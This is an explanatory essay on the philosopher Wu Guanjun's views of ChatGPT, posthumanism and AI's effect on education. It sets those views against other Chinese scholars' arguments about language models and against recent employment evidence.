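# Wu Guanjun on ChatGPT and Large Language Models

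## Who is Wu Guanjun, and how did his writing on ChatGPT reach Chinese readers?

Wu Guanjun (吴冠军) is a Chinese political philosopher who mainly works on technopolitics (技术政治), the study of how technology and politics shape each other. He earned his doctorate in philosophy at Monash University in Australia and is now dean of the School of Politics and International Relations at East China Normal University in Shanghai. Wu had already published one book with "singularity" in its title when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two more followed in 2023 and 2024, both about posthumanism, a family of philosophies in which humans have no privileged place at the centre of knowledge, ethics or politics.

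He is a senior academic with official backing. According to his East China Normal University staff profile, *Wu Guanjun*, he also runs the university's Singularity Institute and heads its Artificial Intelligence Governance Innovation Team. The Ministry of Education has made him a Changjiang Scholar, a title for leading academics, and he is chief expert on a major National Social Science Fund project on postmodern philosophy. The profile credits him with more than 100 papers in journals listed in the CSSCI, the citation index Chinese universities use to judge humanities and social science journals.

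Wu's philosophical background is mostly French and Italian. The University of Göttingen's *Guanjun Wu's brief CV* lists his interests as technopolitics, biopolitics, ecopolitics, critical media politics, political ontology and Lacanian psychoanalysis. Biopolitics is the study of how power governs bodies and populations. Wu translated one of the field's best-known books into Chinese, Giorgio Agamben's *Homo Sacer*, which is about people whom the state has stripped of legal protection. The French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan held that people become who they are by entering a language that existed before them, and that this leaves them with desires they can never quite put into words.

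None of the fourteen English-language publications on Wu's CV, which run from 2014 to 2021, has AI in its title, though his training gives him an obvious reason to be interested in language models. Several apply Lacan to China, including its nationalism, its ancient thought, and, in the book *The Great Dragon Fantasy* (2014), its contemporary thought. The list leaves out everything he published in Chinese, so we can't tell from it when he became interested in AI, only that his English readers had seen little sign of it.

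### Three books, and a title with two meanings

Wu was writing in Chinese about technology before ChatGPT, often through ecology. His article "Two Critical Moments in Contemporary Chinese Technopolitics" (2021) analysed how China conducts its ecological politics in the face of Gaia, a name for the Earth's ecosystem as a whole. "Anthropocene, Capitalocene and Technocene" came out in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. According to East China Normal University's summary, the article is about whether humans can cooperate globally, as bearers of one civilisation, during an ecological upheaval. The three terms in its title are competing names for the present age, based on whether the upheaval is attributed to humanity in general, capitalism or technology.

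*Falling into the Singularity: Political Philosophy in the Anthropocene* (Commercial Press, 2021, with a second edition in 2023) belongs to the same line of work. Writers on AI usually use "singularity" to mean the moment when machine intelligence outruns human understanding, but Wu's institute uses the word more loosely. China Daily's *Experts debate AI, climate change and global tech wars* reports on a conference he led on the theme of "intersecting singularities": climate change, AI, great power competition and the American-led decoupling of technology industries. The book's title may well not refer to AI alone.

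The second book, *From Metaverses to Quantum Realities: Towards a Posthumanist Political Ontology* (CITIC Publishing Group, 2023), starts from the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that technology companies were promoting shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Political ontology is the study of what kinds of things exist in politics, including whether only humans can act and matter there or whether machines, animals and ecosystems can too.

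*See You Again, Sapiens: Techno-Politics and the Posthuman Condition* (Peking University Press, 2024) came next. Its main title in Chinese is 再见，智人. 再见 is the everyday word for "goodbye", but its two characters literally mean "again" and "see", so it also means "see you again". 智人 is the Chinese name for *Homo sapiens* and, like the Latin, means "wise human". A Chinese reader can therefore take the title as a farewell to the wise human or as a promise to meet again. The English title loses most of the sense of farewell.

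### How a language model produces a sentence

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text. Yuan (2024) explains the mechanism for linguists in *ChatGPT 等大模型的语言处理机制及其理论蕴涵*. The model turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers. Words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors, so "cup" is closer to "glass" than to "Tuesday". The vectors then pass through many layers of calculation. In each layer, an attention mechanism adds information from other relevant words to each word's vector, and a feed-forward network processes the result. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next word. During training, the program compares these probabilities with the word that actually came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word more probable. Repeating this over an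 enormous quantity of text is called pretraining, which Zhang, Yang and Xu (2023), in *ChatGPT及生成式人工智能现状及未来发展方向*, count as one of three key techniques behind ChatGPT. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and further training steers it towards the kind they prefer. The third is in-context learning, in which the model picks up a task from examples in the user's request without any change to its internal numbers.

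Suppose the text so far is "She dropped the glass and it". The model might give "broke" a probability of 50 per cent, "shattered" 30 per cent and "sang" close to zero (the figures are invented). The program picks one of the likelier words, say "broke", adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text, adding "into", then "pieces", then a full stop. Attention matters most here at "it", whose vector has to draw on "glass" for "broke" to be the most probable next word. The probability of the whole sentence is the product of the steps, P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁), where each factor is the probability of a word given all the words before it. The model is generative in the sense that it captures how probable whole stretches of text are, whereas a discriminative model, in the contrast that Zhang and colleagues draw, only estimates which category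 a piece of data belongs to. Real systems work with fragments of words as well as whole ones, but they follow the same process. No step checks whether the sentence is true, which is one reason language models hallucinate, meaning they present false statements as fact.

### Posthumanism and transhumanism

The subtitle of Wu's 2023 book places it on the side of posthumanism, which is easily confused with transhumanism. *超人類、後人類與人的可能異化*, an essay on transhumans, posthumans and the possible alienation of humanity, distinguished the two in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* in June 2023. Posthumanism rejects the assumption that humans stand at the centre of biology, ethics and ontology, and stresses how much people overlap with other species and depend on nature. Transhumanism is the project of enhancing humans by biological, technological and cognitive means. The essay treats transhumanism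 as the heir of humanism, because it seeks more of what humanists already admired, while posthumanism draws attention to a crisis in humanism itself. If an implant improves memory, for example, a transhumanist will ask how well it works and who can have it, while a posthumanist is more likely to ask why human memory was the standard in the first place. According to the essay, both camps regard present human nature as a stage on the way to something else. These definitions are the essay's, and Wu, a philosopher, may use the term "posthumanism" differently.

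### The record on ChatGPT

Wu's texts on ChatGPT are much harder to identify than his books. East China Normal University lists none of them. A limited search in Chinese found no essay or interview on the subject whose title, date and outlet could be confirmed, and no independent review or discussion of one. Such texts may still exist, but there is not yet a sound basis for saying which newspapers carried his essays or what reviewers singled out in them.

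The books are the best-documented way Wu's writing reached Chinese readers. Commercial Press and Peking University Press publish mainly for scholars and students. CITIC has a large general list, so the 2023 book, at least, had a publisher whose sales extend far beyond universities.

The only press coverage located is the China Daily report on the conference, which took place on 10 December of an unconfirmed year. It was the third in a series on political science "facing the singularity" (面向奇点). Wu directed both hosts, the School of Politics and International Relations and the Institute for Singularity Politics. The report opened with the speakers' view that AI has become indispensable and is helping to widen the gap between nations, making global governance more urgent. That argument concerns inequality between states rather than language or human uniqueness. The report was in English, and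 the university reposted it on its site under a Chinese headline. Since the coverage consists of a report on an event Wu organised and a repost by his employer, it provides very little evidence of how anyone received his essays.

Wu may have taken part in a written symposium, *How will ChatGPT affect the future of the human beings?* (2023), which fills twenty pages of the *Journal of Guangzhou University*'s fourth issue that year. The topic is close to his, but his participation is unconfirmed, and nothing in the symposium should count as his view unless it appears under his name.

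Chinese scholars in other fields meanwhile disagreed about how much a language model understands. In the summer of 2023, Zhang and colleagues, computer scientists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, listed "more thorough understanding" as an unsolved problem, along with safe and controllable output, continual learning and interpretability. A year later Yuan, a linguist at the University of Macau and Peking University, used ChatGPT's handling of ambiguous pronouns to illustrate its grasp of meaning and common sense. Yuan also argued that the models, by re-creating language, help reveal that human language is distributional (certain words regularly occur together) and predictable, and that linguists should re-examine their theories of syntax and semantics in that light. In a library training lecture at Sichuan University in October 2025, Hu asked whether ChatGPT can be innovative and pointed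 to a 2023 result in which GPT-4 scored in the top 1 per cent for originality on the Torrance Tests, a standard test of creative thinking.

Wu Guanjun can be confused with two other people who have similar names. Wu Jun (吴军), a former Google researcher and former vice-president of Tencent, gave a widely available talk on ChatGPT in a livestream on 3 April 2023. According to 21CTO's *Why ChatGPT Isn't a New Revolution*, he argued that the chatbot was the product of decades of work on language models, together with massive computing power and data, rather than a breakthrough. His argument is not evidence of Wu Guanjun's position. A computer-vision researcher also publishes in English as Guanjun Wu.

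## What does Wu say language models show about language, knowledge and human uniqueness?

Only one essay on generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video) is confirmed as Wu's, and it is mainly about pictures and video. *从Midjourney到Sora* ("From Midjourney to Sora"), published in *Yuejiang Academic Journal* (阅江学刊), discusses Midjourney, which makes images from a written description, OpenAI's Sora, which makes video, and Google DeepMind's Genie, which makes simple game-like worlds that a user can move around in (Wu, 2024). The argument in its abstract also covers talking to a chatbot. Without a 2023 essay to compare it with, it's impossible to tell whether Wu changed his mind, or whether he ever said models could not do something that later models did.

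Wu begins with the idea that the technologies that shape an age also affect how deeply humans know the world and themselves. He thinks the new image and video systems let humans communicate with the world in a new way, even at its physical base. He may have been thinking of Sora, which OpenAI was then promoting as a step towards simulating the physical world. He also reinterprets AIGC, which normally stands for "AI-generated content", as "an impossibly great civilization", a phrase that appears in English even in the Chinese abstract.

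The argument itself compares two kinds of conversation. In Chinese they are 人际互动 (*rénjì hùdòng*, interaction between people) and 人机互动 (*rénjī hùdòng*, interaction between people and machines), two terms that differ by one character and one tone. In steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People's reactions to each other usually come from a build-up of earlier events and words.
2. When someone talks to an AI, their choice of words likewise determines the quality and leaning of what it generates.
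3. The world, in both the physical and the political sense, takes shape through interaction.
4. So the point is to create beauty through mutual contact, not to define it, and the world can only be truly beautiful if people cooperate creatively, with each other and with nonhumans, without assuming boundaries in advance.

The English abstract leaves out "with each other" in the last step, which makes Wu sound more exclusively interested in machines than he does in the Chinese text.

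Steps 1 and 2 are not enough to make an AI a partner. A pianist's touch also affects the quality of a piano's sound, and few people would call the piano a collaborator. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on step 3, but that step applies to everything. If all things take shape through interaction, the piano takes part too, and the argument doesn't identify anything special about AI. Wu could accept that, and his interest in ecology suggests he might. But then the arrival of generative AI would have prompted the argument more than supported it.

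The implication for human uniqueness, the claim that humans have some capacity that nothing else has, is also weaker than it may first appear. Cooperating without assuming a boundary does not mean denying that one exists. A biologist can study how crows use tools without assuming that only humans make them, and may still conclude that some kinds of tool are uniquely human. Wu asks for a similarly open starting point. He names no other philosopher in the abstract. Lacan's account of language would be an obvious addition, but these steps don't depend on it.

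### Does the model have to understand?

Wu doesn't say in his abstract whether a model understands what it produces. Understanding seems irrelevant to his argument, since step 2 only requires the output to respond to the user's words. This is an inference from the argument's structure, and Wu may say otherwise elsewhere.

Wu doesn't mention hallucination either, so it's unclear whether he sees it as a machine fault or as something humans share. The problem is easy to overlook because he uses beauty as the standard, and a picture of a cathedral can be beautiful even if nobody ever built the cathedral. But a scholar has no use for a reference to a book that doesn't exist. To extend the argument from art to knowledge, Wu would need a further premise about how people and machines together find out which of their products are true.

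No critic appears to have criticized Wu by name, but several have attacked views close to his. He doesn't appear to have replied to any of them. One is Xu Yingjin, a philosopher of AI at Fudan University in Shanghai, who wrote *“常人”“自欺”与聊天软件* (2023), a paper on common opinion, self-deception and chat software. Xu regards ChatGPT as a combination of two existing technologies, chatbots and deep learning, with no real scientific innovation. He attributes its partial success to sheer investment in training on huge amounts of human text.

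Xu's first objection uses Martin Heidegger's idea of *das Man*, which Chinese translators render as 常人, roughly "the ordinary person". In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger used it for the anonymous "one" in phrases like "one doesn't do that". In his view, people mostly think and say what "one" thinks and says, without anybody in particular having decided it. According to Xu, ChatGPT copies the opinions of this "one" wholesale and mechanically. The second objection draws on Jean-Paul Sartre, who thought people deceive themselves when they hide from their own freedom, for example by acting as though a job or a social role left them no choice. Xu expects chat software to make such self-deception more common. Someone who lets a chatbot write a difficult letter, for instance, can tell themselves that the wording wasn't really theirs.

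The charge that language models copy common opinion is partly right, although a model's predictions depend on the text so far, so it does not simply return the average view. If a user asks for a heretic's case against the church, the model will probably write what a heretic would. But most people don't ask for heretical views, and training on human feedback probably favours what is already widely acceptable. If the user's words determine the leaning of the output, as Wu argues in the second step, conventional users will mostly get conventional answers, though an original user can get something original.

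Xu also tested ChatGPT's ability to simulate dialogue and concluded that it could not convey the real inner conflicts of literary characters. He said it only imitated existing patterns of character dialogue, so it had no true insight into human psychology. This standard is demanding, because a convincing Hamlet, for instance, has to want revenge and shrink from it in the same speech, and readers will disagree about whether a given speech does both. The result also depends on how the tester phrased the requests, as Wu's second step implies. The paper came out in a fourth issue of 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, so the weakness may have been limited to the earliest version. Showing that every language model must share it would take a separate argument.

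Xu offers something like that argument in a later paper, *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战*, on what the alignment problem means for the Chinese model DeepSeek. Alignment here means making a machine's behaviour fit human behaviour and values. Xu thinks this is difficult because humans disagree, and because an aligned system would have to filter out harmful biases (偏见) while protecting harmless preconceptions (前见), which are part of cultural diversity. He thinks language models can't find the right balance because they rest on behaviourism, the view that what matters about a mind is its outward behaviour. He defines a bias as a preconception that someone holds on to even when faced with a striking counterexample, so whether someone is biased depends on how they process information, not on what they say.

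Suppose two people say that the restaurants on a certain street are bad. One would change their mind after a good meal there, but the other never would. Only the second is biased by Xu's definition, but because their sentences are identical, a model that learns from sentences has little basis for distinguishing them. Xu would instead build AI from cooperating cognitive modules, following functionalism, which defines a mental state by its role in a larger system.

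This is a more serious problem for Wu than the dialogue test. Wu compares the two kinds of conversation by what goes in and what comes out. A critic of behaviourism will reject that comparison, because two exchanges can follow the same outward pattern while different things happen inside the participants. Xu's example of bias is not decisive, though, because people also write about how they changed their minds, or refused to, and a model trained on enough of that writing may learn something about the difference.

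In a 2025 article, Yuan, the linguist who argued that language models show human language to be predictable, develops this kind of reply to the "Chinese room", a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book that matches incoming Chinese characters with suitable outgoing ones. The replies are fluent, but the person understands none of them, and Searle thought that any computer running a program likewise doesn't understand its output. Yuan thinks Plato's cave is a better comparison. Plato's prisoners see only shadows on a wall, but real objects cast those shadows. Similarly, text is full of descriptions of the world, and a language model can use them to reconstruct an approximate model of it.

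Yuan uses the words "table" and "hungry" as tests. Given enough sentences containing them, a model can learn that people put plates on tables, sit at them and walk into them in the dark, and that hungry people look for food, get irritable and stop looking once they have eaten. Yuan concludes that a model can learn how people interact with objects and sensations. He draws on Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, two of the researchers behind today's models, and argues that language models could lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks) even if language is a tool only for communication, not for thought.

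If Yuan is right, an AI's side of a conversation draws on more than the user's choice of words, which supports Wu's case for treating the AI as a participant. Someone defending human uniqueness could then concede language and appeal to sensation instead, since a model may contain a great deal of knowledge about hunger without ever having felt it. Neither Yuan's argument about knowledge nor Wu's argument about interaction answers that defense.

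### Empowered or dethroned

In his abstract, Wu treats language as something that passes between two parties. Wang Xingfu, another philosopher at Fudan, gives it a far larger role. In a May 2023 roundtable piece, *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问* (on the arrival of posthuman civilisation and ChatGPT's ultimate question), Wang argues that human civilisation is a civilisation of natural language, based on the brain of *Homo sapiens*. In his view, GPT has brought AI into natural language and given people a common platform for producing and using knowledge, so it could change the underlying logic of civilisation.

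Wang found opinion about GPT polarised. Some saw a tool that empowers its users. With an internet connection and its ability to translate, it could give them access to all of humanity's stores of knowledge. Others saw a black box with fatal defects, which could not reflect or criticise, learned far less well than humans, and often produced hallucinations and bias. Wang then asks whether GPT empowers humans or is a trap in which they dethrone themselves. Humans pride themselves on being the only conscious animal, and the only one that can speak, think and reason. An AI with humanlike consciousness but without the body's limits on memory and endurance might take their place.

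That last worry depends on machine consciousness, which GPT's fluency doesn't establish. Wang's claim about civilisation doesn't depend on it. If people come to produce and find most of their knowledge through language models, civilisation will change whether or not the models are conscious. Someone can therefore reject the story about the throne as science fiction and still accept the claim about civilisation.

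Wu's thinking suggests an answer to the question of the throne, although he does not give it himself. A throne implies a ranking, and if nobody assumes a boundary between humans and everything else, there is no top place to lose. This answer works well enough for status, but it doesn't address power. Someone who has happily given up the idea that humans rank above everything else can still lose their income to a machine, or have to live with a decision that they can't get anyone to explain. Wu's abstract doesn't mention these or any other dangers, and its tone is hopeful throughout.

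By 2025, power was much more prominent in Wang's writing. In *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思*, on technological breakthroughs and risks in the age of AI, Wang borrows Marx's image of a dominant form of production as a light that changes the colour of everything it falls on, and applies it to AI. DeepSeek's cheap, free and open models had shaken America's technological monopoly, and AI had become a bargaining chip in geopolitics. Wu knows about the geopolitics of AI from the conference he led. But competition between nations over AI is hard to reconcile with a single "impossibly great civilization", and the 2024 abstract doesn't address this difficulty.

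Wang also proposes two measures for understanding the age of AI: how deeply humans and machines collaborate, and how autonomous the AI is. They help clarify whether Wu thinks of AI as a tool or an agent. Wu writes about creative cooperation between humans and nonhumans, which suggests a partner, but he also writes that the user's words determine the quality and leaning of the result, which suggests an instrument. He describes close collaboration but doesn't say how autonomous the AI is. Close collaboration alone doesn't make the AI a partner, since a painter can work very closely with a brush. To show that it is one, Wu would have to say what the AI contributes that its user did not put there.

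### Has a posthuman age arrived?

In *技术现象学视域下赛博格生存的考察* (2026), Wei Meng and Ma Delin reject the claim that the posthuman era is here, which they consider a kind of technological optimism that ignores real harms. They examine life as a cyborg, meaning a human whose abilities are bound up with technology, and describe three stages this century. Internet platforms established a cyborg way of thinking, mobile devices made it part of everyday life, and now people and technology are beginning to form a more symmetrical relationship and collaborate deeply. Wei and Ma reject the posthuman claim because they find that none of this has fundamentally changed how people exist in daily life or brought about a turn in the philosophy of existence.

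The criticism about dates mostly doesn't apply to Wu, because in the 2024 abstract he writes about possibilities and doesn't announce the arrival of an era. Posthumanism need not be about an era. If people have always depended on other species and on their tools, that dependence has no start date. The subtitle of *See You Again, Sapiens* does refer to a "posthuman condition", but that condition could be a long-standing one.

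The harms are harder to answer. Wei and Ma warn that cyborg life turns an individual's world into surface and representation, and makes the ways people live together more and more alike. This is close to Xu's worry about common opinion, and it also applies to beauty. If millions of people create images in conversation with the same few models, each exchange may feel creative while the results grow more similar overall. Wu's standard of mutual contact doesn't cover this, because it applies to one exchange at a time. Wei and Ma discuss remedies including deeper experience of media and slowing down, in the hope that people can enhance themselves and still keep what is their own.

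A different objection comes from within posthumanism. In *Humanism strikes back*, Cadman, Tanner and Pang (2025) warn that posthumanists who don't address tensions in current AI innovation and the influence of anthropomorphism (treating nonhuman things as human) may end up promoting technologies that revive human-centred expansion. They want a posthumanist ethics of generative AI that assesses the risks and benefits of particular technologies in advance, so that it can guide public debate, regulation and research priorities in ways that wholesale enthusiasm or rejection cannot.

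This may be the most damaging objection to Wu, because it accepts his aims. He includes AI by comparing talking to it with talking to a person, which leaves human conversation as the standard for who or what can be a partner. A river or a forest would fail that test. "An impossibly great civilization" also sounds much like the expansion that Cadman and colleagues have in mind. In Wu's defence, he wrote about Gaia before he wrote about Sora, so his nonhumans are probably not limited to those that can reply. His third step, on which the world takes shape through interaction, would also include the river. But if his argument depends on that step, the comparison with conversation is at best an illustration, and the fluency of language models adds very little to the case against human uniqueness.

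## What does Wu think language models mean for education and intellectual work?

Wu set out his views on education and AI in January 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT, and no later text on the subject is certainly his. So there is no list from him of the tasks that language models will take over, and no documented opinion on student essays, examinations, academic publishing or the future of the humanities. In *The Posthuman Condition and Chinese Educational Practice*, Wu (2019) examined why Chinese families are so anxious about education and concluded that the deepest cause was the development of AI.

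Wu had an earlier kind of AI in mind. He cited news reports about 60,000 job cuts at the electronics manufacturer Foxconn as robots replaced workers, a robot that wrote earthquake news very quickly, and a new version of the Go program AlphaGo that taught itself for three days and then beat an older version 100 games to 0. Only the earthquake robot did anything like what a language model does. Applying his forecasts to ChatGPT is therefore an extrapolation, though a fairly natural one, since a program that writes threatens office work more directly than one that plays Go.

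### Education as a risky investment

The main example in Wu's abstract is "investment" in education, which he thinks AI is rapidly making riskier. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose parents spend 600,000 yuan on a child's schooling and tutoring, and the resulting degree brings in an extra 30,000 yuan a year over a forty-year career. If nothing goes wrong, the 600,000 yuan returns 1.2 million.

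Suppose there is also a probability h, each year, that a machine learns to do the work and the extra pay disappears for good. The expected number of years of extra pay is then (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … + (1 − h)⁴⁰. If h is 1 per cent, this comes to about 33 years, worth some 980,000 yuan. If h is 5 per cent, it comes to fewer than 17 years, worth about 500,000 yuan, and the family can expect to lose money. The extra pay could also disappear before the career begins. At 5 per cent a year, there is only a 44 per cent chance that it still exists after sixteen years of schooling.

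Families can't look up the value of h, and that uncertainty may explain their anxiety better than the expected loss does. Parents who can't tell whether the investment is still sound may spend even more on tutoring, because other parents are doing so and there may be fewer good jobs to compete for.

AI may not be the deepest cause. Wu's references include a 2010 article on the investment risk of higher education, which approached it through graduates' trouble finding work and a simultaneous shortage of migrant workers. The article appeared years before AlphaGo, after a decade in which China had rapidly expanded its universities. A surplus of graduates can make a degree a bad investment even without AI. Wu's weaker claim, that AI adds to the risk, is consistent with this. The stronger claim needs evidence that families worry more about AI than about competition from other graduates.

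### The end of education, or education for life

Wu thinks education could either end or become lifelong in what he calls the posthuman condition. By lifelong education he means more than learning outside school; it would also require two changes to teaching itself.

Wu wants to replace the framework in which learning is linear and knowledge represents the world. His alternative is the actor-network, a term from a school of thought that includes the French sociologist Bruno Latour. This school treats any result as the joint work of people and things. For example, a child learns to read with a teacher, but also with a book, a timetable and perhaps a tablet.

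Wu also wants to change who teaches whom, replacing the one-way disciplining of children by adults with "intra-actions" between all actors, including nonhumans. The term comes from the American physicist and philosopher Karen Barad. In an intra-action, things become what they are through their meeting, whereas an interaction takes place between things that are already formed.

The two prospects are a forecast, while the two changes read more like a recommendation, although Wu presents them as part of what lifelong education means. The forecast could easily come true without the changes. If adults spend their working lives taking compulsory retraining courses in which they are drilled by software, education will be lifelong but still one-way. The forecast also leaves out a third possibility, that schools carry on. Even if education brings a poor return, there are reasons to keep schools open,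 because they look after children while parents work and sort applicants for employers.

Wu's abstract doesn't discuss why anyone should still learn what a model can supply, but his idea of intra-action suggests an answer. If the purpose of education is for students to become different people by struggling with a text such as Mencius, a chatbot's translation can't do that for them. A student with such a translation has little reason to learn classical Chinese if education instead consists of handing over correct representations.

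The trouble with this answer is that asking a chatbot is also an intra-action, and it too changes the student, perhaps into someone who always asks a chatbot. So Wu needs a standard for telling good changes from bad ones. The concept of intra-action doesn't provide one, but his sources might. He closes the paper by using the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze to reinterpret Chinese educational thought from before the Qin unification of 221 BC, the period of Confucius and Mencius. He also cites a contemporary Chinese philosopher, Yang Guorong, on the link between learning and becoming fully human. Confucians have a fairly definite idea of what a person should become, but it may not be compatible with posthumanism, and Wu himself asks whether education is merely a humanist enterprise.

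His 2024 essay on image and video models implies a more practical reason to learn. If the user's words determine the quality of what an AI generates, someone who knows nothing about a subject will ask poor questions and get poor answers.

### What is left for scholars

Xu Yingjin, the Fudan philosopher who accused ChatGPT of copying common opinion, applied that practical reason to academic training. In a 2023 paper, he complained that news stories about students cheating with ChatGPT could mislead the public into thinking it useless for serious research, when Chinese scientists were already using it with some success. He argued that people have to get better at organising the knowledge map of a whole field to avoid ChatGPT's defects and benefit from its strengths. Chinese science education isn't especially good at teaching this, so Xu expected language models to force enormous changes in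 how China trains its academics.

A historian of the Taiping Rebellion, for instance, can ask a model to summarise any single study, but only someone who already knows the field as a whole will notice that the model's overview left out the economic historians. This argument was good in 2023 but is weaker now, because current models can search a literature and draft a map of the field themselves. Scholars still need their own map to check the model's, but checking a map takes less time than drawing one and may require fewer scholars.

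Xu was gloomier in a February 2023 paper, *ChatGPT 时代我们的“脸面”何在* ("Where is our 'face' in the age of ChatGPT?"). The title plays on 脸面, which means both the physical face and a person's standing in the eyes of others. Xu describes the physical face as a door that reveals part of what someone is thinking and a wall that conceals the rest. He thinks all social life, including science, depends on this balance. In Liu Cixin's science-fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem*, the aliens have no such wall and can see each other's thoughts. ChatGPT's training text is "faceless" in a different way, because it no longer carries the names of the individuals who supplied the knowledge. According to Xu, both kinds of facelessness threaten a research system built around the standing of leading scientists, and damage what makes scientific creativity possible.

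For example, a chemist might spend five years finding a better catalyst and publish the result partly so that other chemists will know who found it. If the others learn about the catalyst from a chatbot that doesn't say who found it, the chemist gains no reputation from the discovery and has less reason to start another five-year project.

Textbooks have always done something similar. Students learn most of their chemistry without learning who discovered what, and the field has continued. But a discovery usually reaches textbooks long after the discoverer has received credit for it. With a new paper, the first readers could get the findings from a model instead, so Xu's worry depends on whether researchers keep reading each other's papers. It also depends on how the model works. A chatbot that searches the web and names its sources restores some of the credit, while one that invents references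 credits the wrong people. Researchers also work out of curiosity and for a salary, and both motives would remain if the prestige disappeared.

Xu's two papers are hard to reconcile. To organise a field, a scholar has to know who holds which view and who disagrees with whom, and faceless text leaves this out. The more researchers rely on unattributed answers, the worse they are likely to become at organising a field, which he says is the skill they need most.

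Wang Jinlin, also a professor of philosophy at Fudan, is much less troubled by the loss of the individual author. He argues in *“生成式理性”* (2025) that language models are moving knowledge production from human-centred work to joint creation by people and machines. The title means "generative rationality", his name for a kind of cognition defined by its function and embedded in algorithms and in systems where people and machines work together. Unlike traditional accounts of reason, his does not begin with a subject who means something, so a model can take part in generative rationality whether or not it is such a subject.

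He also describes how to build a "generative philosophical model". The methods are fine-tuning (further training on selected texts), prompt engineering (careful wording of instructions) and retrieval-augmented generation (looking up relevant passages and adding them to the request). To build a model of Kant, for example, a team could fine-tune it on Kant's works, instruct it to argue only from Kant's premises, and have it fetch the relevant pages of the *Critique of Pure Reason* for each question. Human experts then judge the output, a role in which Wang Jinlin considers them irreplaceable.

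In mathematics, software can check a formal proof line by line, so "irreplaceable" is too strong there, although somebody still has to decide whether the theorem was worth proving. Philosophy has no such checker, but today's expert judges learned to judge by doing the work themselves, which included writing bad papers about Kant and having them criticized. If models write the papers from now on, Wang Jinlin needs to explain how the next generation will learn to judge.

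Wu is closer to Wang Jinlin than to Xu, because Wu and Wang Jinlin both spread intellectual work over people and machines and play down the individual mind. But Wang Jinlin reserves a role for human expertise, while Wu doesn't reserve one for anybody in the 2019 abstract. Xu is the only one of the three who asks what would make people want to go on doing research.

### The evidence from 2026

People who have just finished their education are the best test of Wu's claim about risk. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) reports a similar pattern in France, where permanent hiring of young people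 has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.

These findings match the direction of Wu's forecast, but the arithmetic above probably needs correcting, because it spread the risk evenly over a career and in both countries the trouble is concentrated at the start. This is especially bad for a family that has just paid for a degree, since a graduate who never gets a first job may never earn the extra pay. If research follows the same pattern, it would also threaten the supply of future experts that Wang Jinlin discusses.

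Neither study measures the return on a degree, and a few years of data can't show what will happen over forty. Wu was also writing about Chinese families. The closest Chinese evidence is ShanghaiTech University's January report (2026), *AI 变革背景下的中国教育现代化*, on modernising education as AI changes the economy. Its summary rejects the traditional belief that a good education keeps people safe. It says that degree subjects with high entrance scores turned out to be the easiest for AI to replace, because so much of the work follows rules, while people whose work depends on emotional support or complex hand-eye coordination were better placed. This strongly supports Wu, since it makes the most sought-after investments the riskiest. But the summary also warns that AI is replacing low-skilled jobs and treats poor rural schooling as a danger to the nation, so going without an education seems to be worse,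 even if having one may no longer guarantee safety.

On 17 July 2026, Wu's own university, East China Normal University, showed InnoAgent, a platform of AI agents for education, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In *一名“90后”的WAIC进阶之路*, Zou (2026) profiles Hao Hao, one of the platform's lead developers, who came to see educational AI as the opposite of general-purpose AI. The makers of general-purpose agents want people to do less and less of a task. A user can hand over something complicated at bedtime and sleep while the agent does it. Hao says nobody can learn that way, so in education the human has to stay involved and the agent has to interact in ways that suit teaching.

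Hao thus gives a plainer reason than Wu for learning what a model can supply, which is that knowing something is a state of the learner, and nobody else can be in that state for them. This is a design principle, though, and the profile gives no results on whether students learn more with the platform. The platform also may not bring about Wu's second change. Hao wants to give every learner the individual teaching that Confucius recommended and that large classes made impossible. A nonhuman would take part, as Wu hoped, but software can adapt its explanations to each child and still deliver the same fixed syllabus in one direction.

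Another Shanghai institution, East China University of Science and Technology, has gone further towards exchange. Its vice-president Wang Huifeng told Jiang (2026), in *AI赋能教育*, that students who keep their heads down in lectures are making a silent protest. In her own classes, they look up when she talks about practice and down again when she repeats the textbook. She thinks teachers should stop being tour guides, who lead everyone along one route, and become coaches. In the university's redesigned classrooms, students sit in groups facing each other, with AI tools at each table, and work on real problems set by the teacher.

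That is close to what Wu recommended in 2019, but one university's reform can't show that one-way teaching is disappearing. The university is also developing an AI agent to evaluate lessons, which would analyse how teachers and students interact and how deeply students discuss the material. Wu wanted to get away from discipline, but a machine that continually assesses how well people converse could bring it back in a new form, even if it is meant to help teachers improve.

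None of this evidence can yet show whether education will end or become lifelong, the two prospects Wu described. He gave no date for either, and schools have neither closed nor opened to people of all ages. Falling enrolment wouldn't settle the question either. ShanghaiTech projects that the pool of students for Chinese higher education will peak at about 91 million in 2032 and then fall steeply, which would threaten local colleges that depend on tuition fees and local government money. If some of them close, a shortage of young people will explain it at least as well as AI does.
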